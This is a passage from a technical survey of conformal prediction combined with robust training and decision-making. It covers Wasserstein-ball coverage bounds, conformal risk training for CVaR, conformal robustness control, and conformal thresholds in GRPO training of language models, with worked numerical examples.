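where f_k(y | x) is the probability of y at source k. The weight λ_k(x) is zero for any source that the set covers more often than required. The method estimates the probabilities and weights from training data and uses minus the sum as a single score for all sources. The union of the sources' sets is then simply the set at the highest of their thresholds. Because calibration uses separate data, errors in the estimates affect the size of the sets but not the coverage guarantee.

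In simulations with three sources and six classes, this score produced sets 34% smaller than a union of standard sets. In regression, the intervals were about 22% narrower. Yang and Jin also predicted a wealth index from satellite images of urban and rural areas. Calibrating on only one type of area could lower coverage on the other to about 60%, while their method kept coverage close to 90% on both.

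The training method most closely related to this is group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss of any group:

min over θ of max over k of E_{P_k}[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ]

Group DRO and Yang and Jin's method both protect against every mixture of the sources, and for both the worst mixture is always a single source. Group DRO limits the average loss, while Yang and Jin limit the probability of a miss and minimise the set size. A network trained with group DRO would still need calibration for each source. Neither method guarantees anything for a new hospital whose patients don't resemble a mixture of those at the existing hospitals.

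### One bound for every model and threshold

All the thresholds so far need calibration data that had no influence on the model. *Risk-controlling Prediction with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Iutzeler and Mazoyer, 2025) removes this requirement by using a ball of distributions, so the same data can serve for training and calibration.

They use a ball of radius r around the sample in type-2 Wasserstein distance, which measures the root-mean-square distance that probability mass must move. For a regression model f_θ and an interval that extends q to each side of the prediction, the worst-case probability of a miss is

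B(θ, q) = sup over Q in the ball of Q( |y − f_θ(x)| ≥ q )

The guarantee follows in four steps.

1. Choose r so that the true distribution lies in the ball with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample. Whether it does depends on the sample and the true distribution, but not on any model.
2. If it does, the true distribution is one of those in the supremum for every θ and every q.
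3. The true probability of a miss is then at most B(θ, q) for every model and threshold at once.
4. Any pair with B(θ, q) ≤ α therefore has at least 1 − α coverage, however the optimiser found it.

With a separate bound for each of 100 models, the failure probabilities add up. Here a bound can fail only if the sample is too far from the true distribution, and this event is the same for all models and has probability at most δ. Adding s to the radius is enough to extend the argument to new data from a distribution at distance s from the original one.

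The worst-case distribution moves points that are just inside the interval to just outside it. Suppose a model has errors of 1 through 10 on ten training points, only the outcomes can move, and r is 0.5. The mean squared distance they move can be at most 0.25, which allows a total of 2.5 over the ten points. If the interval's half-width is 11, moving the point with error 10 to the edge uses 1 of that total. Moving the point with error 9 would take 4, so the remaining 1.5 can move only 37.5% of its probability. The worst-case probability of a miss is therefore 13.75%, although the interval covers all ten training points. A half-width of 11.6 lowers it to about 10%.

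Training can minimise B over the model's parameters for a given half-width. This is a conformal robust objective in the literal sense, since it is the worst-case probability, across distributions, that an interval misses the true value.

### What the experiments show

In the first experiment, Iutzeler and Mazoyer kept training and calibration separate. They fitted a linear regression with five inputs to 500 simulated points, calibrated it on another 250, and tested it on 250 more. They repeated this 100 times, aiming for at least 90% coverage in 95% of runs. The Wasserstein bounds met this aim with narrower intervals than the standard Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds.

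These are weak baselines. With 250 calibration points, the Hoeffding bound sets the half-width to the 245th smallest error. The exact Beta calculation gives the same guarantee with the 234th smallest, which makes the intervals about 19% narrower if the errors are normally distributed. The paper does not include this calculation in its comparison.

The second experiment added noise to the test inputs, moving them by a root-mean-square distance of 0.612. Iutzeler and Mazoyer estimated that sampling error required a radius of 0.894, so the total should be at least 1.506. The results agreed with this:

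| Radius | Coverage on unshifted data | Coverage on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Too low | Too low |
| 1.0 | Sufficient | Too low |
| 2.0 | Sufficient | Sufficient |

The Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals were so wide that they maintained coverage under quite large shifts, although no theory guaranteed it. The agreement with 1.506 may also be partly luck, because 0.894 appears to belong to a version of the bound that moves only the outcomes, whereas the shift moved only the inputs. In linear regression, the error caused by moving an input is proportional to that input's coefficient, so the radius required in outcome units depends on the coefficients as well as on the distance of 0.612.

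Only the third experiment tested joint training. It fitted a degree-four polynomial to 200 points from a curve with normally distributed noise. One version fitted the polynomial by ordinary least squares and then computed the worst-case bound. The joint version chose the polynomial that minimised that bound. At every half-width tested, joint training reduced both the bound and the miss rate on 1,000 new points.

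However, the jointly trained curve could lie far from the true one. With a narrow interval, any curve that passes close to some of the points can be optimal, and with a very wide interval a rough trend is enough. In between, the objective favors the same kind of model as the earlier choice of model D over model C, because the size of an error does not matter once the interval misses. Iutzeler and Mazoyer acknowledge that prediction performance suffers, and suggest adding the worst-case conformal loss to an ordinary loss as a penalty.

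This experiment is encouraging but limited. The paper reports no repeated runs, and the optimiser used a smoothed version of the yes-or-no loss. The paper also does not compare the method with the obvious alternative for a small data set, which is to train a model on part of the 200 points and calibrate it on the rest.

### How large the radius must be

For data with d dimensions, the proven radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) as the number of samples n grows. Halving it in ten dimensions takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much data. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so reducing the radius by just 10% would take about 10¹⁴⁰ times as many images. The rate is slow because the ball must contain the whole distribution of inputs and outcomes, including details that no model in use would depend on.

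The proof also has constants that nobody can compute explicitly, and its condition on extreme values excludes even the normal distribution, which generated the noise in the experiments. Iutzeler and Mazoyer therefore use a radius proportional to 1/√n. Others have proved that this faster rate is enough for many DRO objectives, but their assumptions fail here, mainly because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the interval.

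With an unproven radius, the bound can be wrong for the memorising model. Suppose a model reproduces all 250 outcomes in a data set like that of the first experiment, where the noise has a standard deviation of 20. If the ball allows only the outcomes to move, then B is r²/q² whenever q is at least r. With r = 0.894, a half-width of 2.8 gives a worst-case miss probability of 10%. But the noise prevents any model from covering more than about 11% of new outcomes with intervals that narrow. In the first experiment this version of the bound was harmless because the model had been trained on other data.

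Allowing inputs to move as well gives more protection. A small move can take an input from one stored point's neighbourhood into another's, where the model returns a different outcome, so memorising raises the worst-case miss probability. The joint experiment used a bound of this kind. A radius proportional to 1/√n has not been proven large enough for a flexible network.

Iutzeler and Mazoyer suggest holding out a small part of the data to choose the radius by cross-validation. But this requires the separate data that the method was meant to avoid, and ordinary calibration needs only 29 held-out examples to guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence. That guarantee uses the largest of the 29 scores as the threshold, so the intervals would be wide, with an average coverage of 96.7%. Joint training is therefore most useful when data are scarce and have few dimensions.

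### Other bounds that allow reuse

Other bounds also hold for many models at once. Their looseness depends on the model's complexity instead of the data's dimension.

| Bound | Holds for | Gets looser with | Requires, besides independent data | Allows for a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting models | K models, every threshold | The logarithm of K | A list of models fixed beforehand | No |
| PAC-Bayes | Every random choice of model | The distance from a prior | A prior fixed beforehand | No |
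| Scenario approach | The solution of a convex problem | The number of free parameters | Convexity | No |
| Wasserstein ball | Every model and threshold | The dimension of the data | A valid radius | Yes |

The counting bound uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, √( log(2K/δ) / (2n) ). It can apply to a continuous family of models if each parameter is stored with limited precision. A polynomial of degree four has five coefficients, so at 16 bits each there are K = 2⁸⁰ possible polynomials. With δ = 0.05 and n = 200, the possible loss of coverage is 38 percentage points. Guaranteeing 90% coverage with this bound would require almost 3,000 examples, even if the intervals covered all of them.

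PAC-Bayes bounds (short for "probably approximately correct" and Bayes) replace the number of models with a measure of how much training has changed the model. Before seeing the data, the user chooses a prior, which is a probability distribution over models. Training produces another distribution, the posterior, and the system draws a model from it at random. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, a standard version of the bound holds for every posterior simultaneously:

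miss rate on new data ≤ miss rate on the sample + √( (KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

Both miss rates are averages over the posterior, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. With n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and KL = 5, the last term is 0.078, so guaranteeing 90% coverage requires a miss rate of at most 2.2% on the sample. If KL is above about 13, this version can't guarantee 90% coverage at any sample miss rate. A tighter version raises that limit to about 98 for a posterior whose intervals miss none of the sample.

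A network with a million weights can easily exceed either limit, because even an average contribution of 0.001 per weight gives a KL of 1,000. A common remedy is to train the prior on part of the data to keep the posterior close to it. But the bound must then use the remaining data, which is again data splitting. The guarantee also applies to a randomly drawn model, not to the single network that most teams deploy.

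For small convex problems, the scenario approach gives much better results. Long and colleagues describe it as a way to bound how often a convex problem's solution, fitted to sampled constraints, violates a new constraint. Suppose a team looks for the polynomial of degree four with the narrowest band that contains all 200 training points. The problem has six free variables (five coefficients and the half-width), so the probability of missing a new point is, at worst, distributed as Beta(6, 195). That probability is at most 3% on average, and at most about 5.2% with 95% confidence. The team needs no held-out data, no radius and no assumption about the noise.

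This objective minimises the largest error in the sample, which equals CVaR with a tail fraction of 1/n, so it is a robust objective, and it has its own coverage guarantee. But the band has to reach the most extreme of the 200 points, which makes it wider than a 90% interval needs to be. A refinement lets the team discard a few points but loosens the bound. With six free numbers and 200 points, the team can discard two and still guarantee 90% coverage with 95% confidence. This guarantee does not extend to training a neural network, which is not a convex problem. Scenario bounds exist for non-convex problems, but they depend on how many training examples determine the solution, which for a large network may be nearly all of them.

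## Training for tail risk and decisions under a conformal guarantee

Coverage counts every miss equally, however harmful. But a program that marks tumours in medical images can overlook 2% of a tumour or all of it, and a battery operator can lose one dollar or a thousand in a day. Conformal risk control bounds the average of a loss that reflects how bad each miss is. Newer methods extend it to tail risk, and related ones use conformal sets to choose actions. Several of these methods also include the calibration step when training the model.

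### Conformal risk control

The user sets a single parameter λ, which makes the system bolder as it rises. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration example i. The method requires that no loss ever falls as λ rises, and that no loss exceeds a known bound B. The user then takes the largest λ for which

( L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on a new exchangeable example is at most α. With losses between 0 and 1, n = 99 and α = 0.1, the 99 losses may add up to at most 100 × 0.1 − 1 = 9. Their average, the empirical risk, may therefore be at most 9/99, or about 0.091.

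The proof resembles the rank argument.

1. Imagine that the user also knew the new example's losses, and took the largest λ at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. Call this value λ*.
2. This choice treats all n + 1 examples alike, so by exchangeability the new example's expected loss at λ* is at most α.
3. The actual rule puts B in place of the new example's loss. B is at least as large, so the rule never picks a λ above λ*.
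4. Losses never fall as λ rises, so the new example's loss at the chosen λ is no higher than at λ*.

If the loss is 1 when a prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise, the rule allows nine misses among 99 examples. The threshold is then the 90th smallest score, as in split conformal prediction.

For tumour images, a network gives each pixel a probability, and the program marks every pixel whose probability is at least λ. The loss is the share of the tumour's pixels that the program leaves unmarked, and it never falls as λ rises. Setting α = 0.05 limits the average loss to 5%, but the program could still miss one tumour in twenty completely if it marked every pixel of the others.

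### From the average to the tail

In that example the mean loss is 5%, but the CVaR of the worst tenth of images is 50%. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extend conformal risk control to CVaR, which the original paper on the method had left as an open question. They fix a number τ in advance and replace each loss with

τ + (1/β) · max( L(λ) − τ, 0 )

where β is the tail fraction. CVaR is the minimum of this expression's mean over all τ, so the mean at any fixed τ is at least as large as the CVaR. The new loss also never falls as λ rises. Ordinary conformal risk control can therefore keep its mean at or below α, which keeps the CVaR there too. The same argument works for a wider family of risk measures that includes entropic risk.

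The value of τ must not depend on the calibration data. Yeh and colleagues choose the value that allows the largest λ on the training set.

Controlling tail risk requires more calibration data than controlling the mean because the worst-case term B is larger. With losses between 0 and 1, τ = 0 and β = 0.1, B rises from 1 to 10. A limit of α = 0.3 then requires at least 33 calibration examples, compared with three for the mean, and 33 are enough only if their losses sum to at most 0.02.

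CVaR control also relaxes the monotonicity condition. Suppose a battery operator plans a day's charging and discharging from forecast prices, then multiplies the whole plan by a λ between 0 and 1. Raising λ increases the loss on days when the plan loses money and reduces it on profitable days. Ordinary conformal risk control does not allow the loss to rise with λ on some days and fall on others, but CVaR control allows it when τ is at least zero. The loss is zero at λ = 0, so on a profitable day it starts at or below τ and only falls as λ grows. The transformed loss for that day is therefore constant, and the proof still works.

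### Gradients through the calibrated parameter

A strict limit can make a finished model nearly useless. If a network gives a few tumour pixels very low probabilities, λ has to fall until the program marks most of the healthy tissue as well. Conformal risk training changes the network so that it can meet the limit at a lower cost. Let ℓ be that cost, such as the share of healthy pixels that the program marks. As in conformal training, each step splits the batch into a calibration half and a prediction half. It finds the largest λ that meets the risk limit on the first half, computes the average cost ℓ on the second half at this λ, and updates the weights θ with the gradient

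dℓ/dθ = ∂ℓ/∂θ + (∂ℓ/∂λ) · (dλ/dθ)

The last factor measures how the permitted λ changes with the weights. In the tumour task, the empirical risk jumps each time λ passes the probability of a tumour pixel, so the chosen λ equals the probability of one particular pixel and has the same gradient. Raising that pixel's probability lets λ rise, which removes false alarms in every image. But because the gradient depends on a single pixel, it is probably noisy in the same way as the batch quantile in conformal training. In the battery task, λ solves a convex problem, and its gradient comes from differentiating that problem's optimality conditions.

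After training, a fresh calibration set determines the λ for actual use.

Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a network already trained to outline polyps in colonoscopy images, with limits of 1%, 5% and 10% on the average share of polyp pixels missed. All the methods they compared met the limits. At the 1% limit, calibrating without conformal risk training gave false positive rates as high as 80%, and further training with cross-entropy did not fix this. Conformal risk training lowered the false positive rate by 23% to 42% on average, depending on the limit.

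In the battery task, including calibration in training improved the average result by 7.2% to 22.6% over calibration alone, at every CVaR limit and tail fraction tested. Training the price forecaster on the operator's costs without the calibration step brought no improvement once the CVaR limit applied, so the gain did not come from training on those costs alone.

The CVaR bound was somewhat cautious. With a limit of 2, the measured CVaR was 1.6 for both the worst tenth and the worst twentieth of days. In both cases, the best τ was at or near zero, where the method in effect limits the average of all positive losses to αβ. Moving from the worst tenth to the worst twentieth halved that limit, and the average gain fell from 8.6 to 4.3.

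The guarantee still requires exchangeable data and a valid upper bound B on the loss. For the battery, Yeh and colleagues set B to 100λ because no loss at full scale exceeded 100 in their training and validation data. A price spike could push the loss above this bound, and the guarantee would then no longer hold. In a market with legal limits on prices, it would be possible to prove a bound.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, do not assume exchangeability. They leave the model unchanged and adjust λ after every round, lowering it when the transformed loss exceeds α and raising it otherwise, while a second update adjusts τ. After T rounds, the CVaR of the losses so far is at most α plus a term of order 1/√T, even if an adversary chose the losses. This term shrinks slowly. For losses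 between 0 and 1 and CVaR over the worst tenth of rounds, the constants in the proof put it at roughly 0.3 after 10,000 rounds. The method also needs a fallback action with the lowest possible loss. The bound applies to the whole sequence and gives no probability for the next case.

### Actions that are safe for a whole set

Robust optimisation sounds like robust training but solves a different problem. Adversarial training and DRO put a maximum inside the training loss, and the result is a set of model parameters. Robust optimisation starts with a set U(x) of possible outcomes for one case, and the result is an action:

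z(x) = the action z that minimises max over y in U(x) of φ(y, z)

Here φ(y, z) is the loss if the decision-maker takes action z and the outcome is y. The risk certificate r(x) is the maximum loss over outcomes in U(x) at the chosen action. If U(x) is a conformal set with 90% coverage, the actual loss is at most r(x) with probability at least 90%, because the loss can exceed r(x) only when the outcome falls outside the set. The model behind the set may have been trained in the ordinary way.

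Sets with equal coverage can lead to very different actions. In *End-to-End Conformal Calibration for Optimization Under Uncertainty*, Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2024) therefore train the network that shapes the set on the loss of the resulting action. Each training step computes a conformal threshold from half the batch, solves the robust problem for every example in the other half, and measures the loss of each action at the true outcome. The gradient passes back through both the solution and the threshold. They differentiate the batch quantile exactly instead of smoothing it, which is simpler and faster, but the threshold's gradient comes from a single calibration example.

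The robust problem must be quick to solve, which usually restricts the sets to boxes or ellipsoids. Yeh and colleagues also use a partially input-convex neural network, whose output is convex in y but can depend on x in any way. The resulting sets can approximate any convex shape, and the robust problem remains convex if the loss is linear in the outcome. Training on the task loss alone sometimes got stuck in poor solutions, so they trained with an ordinary loss first, then fine-tuned on the task loss.

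On the battery problem, end-to-end training gave a lower task loss than separate training and optimisation for every set shape and at all four error rates, from 1% to 20%. With the flexible sets, the improvement reached 42% over the best separately trained boxes and 209% over the best separately trained ellipsoids, though both maxima reflect a better shape as well as better training. Coverage stayed close to the target after the final split calibration, so the gain did not come from covering less.

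Those results used randomly chosen days for training and testing. When Yeh and colleagues trained on the first 80% of days and tested on the last 20%, end-to-end training kept its advantage in task loss, but coverage fell below the guaranteed level. Ellipsoids and the flexible sets tended to do worse than boxes, perhaps because they overfit the earlier prices. An operator always calibrates on past data, so this test is closer to actual use than a random split.

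### Constraining the decision instead of the set

Suppose an operator must buy one unit of electricity at a price that is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and wants a cost certificate that holds with 90% probability. The central 90% interval runs from about 17 to 83, so the certificate is 83. But prices below 17 also fall outside the interval, and they only lower the cost. The cost is therefore at most 83 with 95% probability, and a certificate of 76 would be enough for 90%. Even the narrow interval from 70 to 76, which contains only about 6% of prices, gives that certificate.

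Coverage is thus sufficient for a reliable certificate but not necessary. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Robustness Control*, replace the coverage requirement with a direct one:

min over θ of E[ r_θ(X) ] subject to P( φ(Y, z_θ(X)) ≤ r_θ(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

The robustness of the decision is the probability in the constraint. In the paper's illustration with two investments, sets with 90% coverage gave 98% robustness and a certificate of 1.93, while sets with 56% coverage gave 90% robustness and a certificate of 1.25.

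The advantage depends on the shape of the sets. In the electricity example, the half-line of all prices up to 76 has 90% coverage and gives the same certificate as the direct constraint. In general, a user can take the best action and its certificate, and define the set as all outcomes whose loss under that action stays within the certificate. This set has at least 90% coverage, so a coverage constraint does not worsen the certificate when shapes are unrestricted. Hu and colleagues note that Kiyani and colleagues reached this equivalence earlier. The advantage arises with boxes and ellipsoids, which have to cover harmless outcomes along with harmful ones. For losses linear in the outcome, the flexible convex sets of the end-to-end method could in principle recover much of the gain.

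Hu and colleagues train the model by smoothing the yes-or-no constraint and attaching a multiplier that rises while the model violates the constraint. They tested portfolios of 15 stocks drawn from 64 US companies, using data from 2012 to 2020. The table shows their results for a 90% target, in per cent per day, with gains shown as negative losses.

| Set and method | Certificate | Average loss | Robustness |
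|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid, separate training and calibration | 6.35 | −0.069 | 99.9% |
| Ellipsoid, end-to-end | 5.00 | −0.071 | 98.6% |
| Ellipsoid, Conformal Robustness Control | 1.03 | −0.077 | 90.8% |
| Box, separate training and calibration | 3.79 | −0.051 | 99.9% |
| Box, end-to-end | 2.13 | −0.046 | 96.7% |
| Box, Conformal Robustness Control | 1.16 | −0.055 | 90.9% |

The certificates shrink far more than the average results improve. Much of the difference arises because the other methods exceed the robustness target. A fairer test would shrink their sets until every method had 90% robustness. This would separate the benefit of the new constraint from the benefit of training with it.

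These figures appear to come from the version without a final calibration. For that version, Hu and colleagues prove a bound that holds for all models in a class at once, so the same data can be used for both training and the guarantee. The bound is very loose. With ten parameters and 1,500 examples, its main term allows robustness to fall about 82 percentage points below the target. Reducing this shortfall to five points would take around 750,000 examples.

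A calibrated version holds out part of the data and uses it to adjust one number, the radius of the set. Like full conformal prediction, it tries every possible outcome for the new case. It keeps an outcome if the loss stays within the certificate at the radius that outcome implies, then chooses the robust action for the outcomes it kept. This guarantees 90% robustness for any sample size. The kept outcomes include the true one with at least 90% probability, so the guarantee again comes from coverage, but the shape of the covered set depends on the loss.

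### When each case has its own distribution

Two patients with identical records can have different chances of responding to a drug, because the records leave out relevant biology. *Conformal-DRO* tries to protect decisions against the next patient's own outcome distribution instead of the average over similar patients. Nobody observes these individual distributions, and each patient supplies only one outcome.

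The method gets around this with Markov's inequality. If a conformal set has 98% coverage, patients' individual distributions put at most 2% of their probability outside it on average. The chance that the next patient's distribution puts more than 10% outside is therefore at most 0.02/0.1, or 20%. The ambiguity set consists of all distributions with at most 10% outside, so it contains the next patient's distribution with a probability of at least 80%. If the highest cost is 100 inside the conformal set and 500 outside it, the highest expected cost over the ambiguity set is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 500 = 140. Combining several coverage levels gives a tighter bound.

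In a simulated stock-ordering problem where a hidden event affected demand, the new method's ambiguity sets contained the true distribution in about 95% of cases, against a target of 80%. A Wasserstein ball around the average distribution contained it in 35%. However, the new method's decisions cost an average of 1.32 more than the best decision, compared with 0.85 more for the Wasserstein ball. The Wasserstein method's cost certificate also held in 85% of cases, which met the 80% target, although the method doesn't guarantee this. Both methods used the exact average distribution, which a real user would have to estimate.

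### Conformal thresholds in reinforcement learning

Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *C-GRPO*, use conformal thresholds to decide how much computation to spend while training a language model. They start from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt, checks which are correct, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the answers are all correct or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the group, so a fixed group size of 32 wastes computation on easy prompts.

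C-GRPO starts with two answers and increases the number to 4, 8, 16 and then 32, stopping early if the conformal set contains a single answer. At each size, it ranks the distinct answers by frequency and builds the set with the cumulative score. For example, if seven of eight samples give 42 and one gives 40, the answer 40 has a score of 0.875. A threshold of 0.8 excludes it and sampling stops, while a threshold of 0.9 includes it and sampling continues. C-GRPO computes the thresholds from 200 separate prompts with known answers and recomputes them every 50 training steps. For programming tasks, the score is instead the position of the first program that passes its tests.

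Across six benchmarks, the average group at the end of training had 49% to 70% fewer answers than 32. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, C-GRPO reached 57.2% accuracy with an average of 10.4 answers per prompt, while ordinary GRPO reached 54.8% with 32. Fayyazi and colleagues treat the accuracies as equal because the standard error is about three points.

These savings do not account for calibration. Each recalibration generates 32 answers to each of 200 prompts, or 6,400 answers. Ordinary GRPO, with four prompts per step, generates the same number in 50 steps. C-GRPO therefore generates more answers in total than ordinary GRPO, however long the training lasts. Fayyazi and colleagues still report a threefold speed-up, because generating answers in large batches outside the training loop is much faster. In a short test of their released code, which uses small batches, calibration took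 36% to 47% of the training time.

### Exchangeability when the policy changes

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model that generates the answers. The coverage theorem in *C-GRPO* assumes a fixed policy, and Fayyazi and colleagues argue that the theorem applies again at each recalibration because the policy is frozen then. Their argument holds for the first calibration, but later ones have two problems.

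The policy changes with every training step, but the thresholds stay fixed for 50 steps. After the first step, the answers to the calibration prompts come from an older version of the policy than the answers to the training prompts. Their scores are then no longer exchangeable, so the exact guarantee applies to at most one step in 50.

How much coverage can fall depends on how far the policy moves. If the distribution of a single answer changes by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01, then by Pinsker's inequality the probability of any event involving k answers changes by at most √(k × 0.01/2). That is 10 percentage points for groups of two and 40 for groups of 32. The actual loss may be much smaller. Fayyazi and colleagues found that recalibrating every 25 steps brought no measurable gain in accuracy, which they take as a sign that the policy moves slowly. But they measured coverage at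 the recalibration points, where outdated thresholds would reduce it least.

The experiments also used the same 200 prompts for every calibration. The thresholds affect how many answers the model trains on, so the later model depends on those prompts. Generating new answers to the same prompts does not remove this dependence. It is probably weak, since it passes through only a few numbers, but the proof does not account for it. A valid version would draw new prompts for each calibration.

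Even with a frozen policy, the basic guarantee applies to one group size chosen in advance. C-GRPO tries up to five sizes and stops at the first one that qualifies, so the bound on wrong stops is five times the error rate, or 60% at an error rate of 12%. Dividing the error rate by five restores the guarantee but makes early stopping rare for weak models. A wrong stop does limited damage, since the model mostly just misses a chance to learn from that prompt.

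By a separate theorem, if prompts come from a different source, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions. The table shows the results for a model trained and calibrated on GSM8K, with a target of 88%.

| Test prompts | Reported distance | Lower bound on coverage | Measured coverage |
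|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 87.5% | 87.9% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.06 | 81.5% | 83.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.5% | 76.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond, graduate-level science | 0.29 | 58.5% | 70.4% |

The lower bound of 58.5% is informative only if the distances are right, and Fayyazi and colleagues estimated them from a few features, such as the share of prompts solved and the overlap in vocabulary. Two sources can be similar in these features and still share no prompts. School word problems and graduate science questions hardly overlap, so the true distance between them must be close to 1, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The theorem also holds with the distance between the two distributions of scores, which could be much smaller. But estimating that distance requires new prompts with known answers, and a team that has those can recalibrate instead.

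### How close these come to a conformal robust objective

| Method | What training changes | What the guarantee covers | Fresh data it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk training | The model, through the calibrated λ | The mean or CVaR of a chosen loss | A new calibration set |
| End-to-end conformal calibration | The model that shapes the outcome set | Coverage, and so the certificate | A new calibration set |
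| Conformal Robustness Control, calibrated | The model that shapes the outcome set | The certificate | A held-out part of the data |
| Conformal-DRO | The weights on coverage levels; the predictor stays fixed | The next case's own distribution | A calibration set separate from the tuning data |
| C-GRPO | The language model | Coverage at one group size, for a frozen policy | New prompts at each recalibration |

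C-GRPO is the furthest from a conformal robust objective. Its training loss contains no worst case, and its thresholds control only how many answers the model generates. Conformal-DRO has a worst case over distributions and a conformal guarantee, but it doesn't train the predictor. The end-to-end method and Conformal Robustness Control train a model for robust decisions, but their guarantee limits only how often the loss exceeds the certificate, so the 10% of losses allowed to exceed it can be of any size.

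Conformal risk training with conditional value at risk (CVaR) comes closest to joining conformal prediction and robust training, because CVaR is a special case of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). If the final calibration limits the average loss over the worst tenth of cases to α, the expected loss on new data is at most α even if some kinds of cases are up to ten times as common as before. A hospital whose new clinic sees older patients would have this protection without estimating the shift, provided that such patients are at most ten times as common at the clinic as in the old data.

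The protection does not extend to cases that the original data could not contain, such as attacked images or pictures from a new type of camera. For the shifts it does cover, it requires much higher coverage on the original data. If the loss is whether a set misses the true label, the CVaR of the worst tenth is ten times the miss rate, so 90% coverage under all of these shifts requires 99% coverage on the original data. Training can make predictions that meet this requirement less conservative, as when it reduced false alarms in the polyp images, but those experiments used unshifted data.

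## What a joint design would have to guarantee in deployment

A claim such as "90% coverage under attack" is too vague to design for. If a hospital wants a robustly trained diagnostic model that returns conformal prediction sets, it has to settle at least six points before anyone trains or calibrates the model. It could settle them as follows.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Which probability? | At least 95% coverage, for at least 95% of possible calibration sets |
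| Over which data? | Patients of the new clinic, whose distribution is within 0.03 of the calibration patients' in total variation |
| Against which perturbations? | Any change to a scan within an ℓ2 radius of 0.125 |
| For which patients? | Each of four named age groups, as well as the average patient |
| At what set size? | At most three diagnoses on average |
| For how long? | Six months, or until the model, the scanner or the referral rules change |

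The size limit is necessary because a model that always lists every diagnosis meets all the coverage requirements. No distribution-free theorem can guarantee small sets in advance, so the hospital has to measure set size on separate test cases. If the sets are too large, it can retrain the model, collect more calibration data, or relax one of the other requirements.

### The same threat in training and calibration

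Engineers can train a network against one threat and certify it against another without invalidating the coverage proof, but the prediction sets may then be useless. Suppose they train against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel value. Changes that small raise a label's score (one minus its probability) by at most 0.05, but changes of 8/255 can raise it by up to 0.40. If the ordinary threshold is 0.85, certifying against 2/255 raises it to 0.90, which admits labels with a probability of at least 0.10. Certifying against 8/255 raises it to 1.25, which admits every label.

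The opposite mismatch wastes accuracy. A network trained at 8/255 but certified only at 2/255 has probably lost some accuracy on ordinary images to gain protection that its guarantee doesn't cover. The kind of threat matters as much as the radius, since training against altered pixels may not help at all in a clinic whose patients are older than those in the training data.

*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) bounds how much coverage a finished model can lose under a shift. If the inputs of each class move by at most r and the classes stay equally common, the loss is at most C · L · r. Here C is the highest density of the scores, and L is the most that a score can change per unit of distance. Robust training can lower L and so tighten this bound.

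Their experiments show how large the loss can be. They trained classifiers on ordinary images, set a coverage target of 80%, then altered the images' appearance and added noise. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10.

| Noise level | Coverage, calibrated on original images | Coverage, recalibrated on labelled noisy images | Average set size after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 75.9% | 80.2% | 1.02 |
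| 0.9 | 51.5% | 79.8% | 2.34 |
| 1.5 | 30.0% | 80.0% | 5.06 |

Recalibration restored coverage at every level, but at the highest level the sets contained five of the ten labels on average. Only a better model could make those sets much smaller.

### An error budget

A specification with several allowances needs a way of adding them up. Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, prove a bound that does this. They apply it to optimisation software, but the proof works for split conformal prediction in general. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n independent calibration examples,

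coverage ≥ 1 − α − ρ − √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

where ρ is the largest total variation distance that the user allows between the calibration data and the new data. The hospital wants 95% coverage with ρ = 0.03 and δ = 0.05.

| | n = 2,000 | n = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance for the shift | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Allowance for an unlucky calibration set | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Total | 0.060 | 0.040 |
| Largest α that leaves 95% coverage | None | 0.010 |

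With 2,000 examples, the allowances exceed the permitted 5% miss rate, so this bound can't guarantee 95% coverage for any positive α. With 20,000 examples, calibrating at about 99% is enough.

The bound is sufficient but not tight. The hospital needs 98% coverage on the original distribution to keep 95% after the shift. By the exact Beta calculation, using the 1,971st smallest of 2,000 scores as the threshold achieves this for 95% of calibration sets. A hospital with 2,000 patients can therefore meet its target by calibrating at about 98.5%, and one with 20,000 patients can do so at about 98.2%.

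No such refinement reduces the allowance for the shift. In the worst case, a shift of size ρ turns a fraction ρ of cases from hits into misses, so a 95% target cannot be met if ρ is 0.05 or more, unless the sets include nearly everything. The hospital also has to justify its value of ρ, which in practice is mainly a judgement about future changes.

Attacks on single inputs add no term to the 5% error budget, though protecting against them makes the sets larger. A certified set contains the true label whenever the clean input's score is at or below the ordinary threshold. The bound above limits how often the score exceeds that threshold after the shift, so it also holds if an attacker then alters every input within the certified radius.

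### Coverage for individuals and groups

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25. Ordinary coverage permits this because it is an average over all patients. Patients would prefer 95% coverage for people exactly like them, but earlier proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman show that any method guaranteeing this for every distribution must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input value, except those that occur with positive probability.

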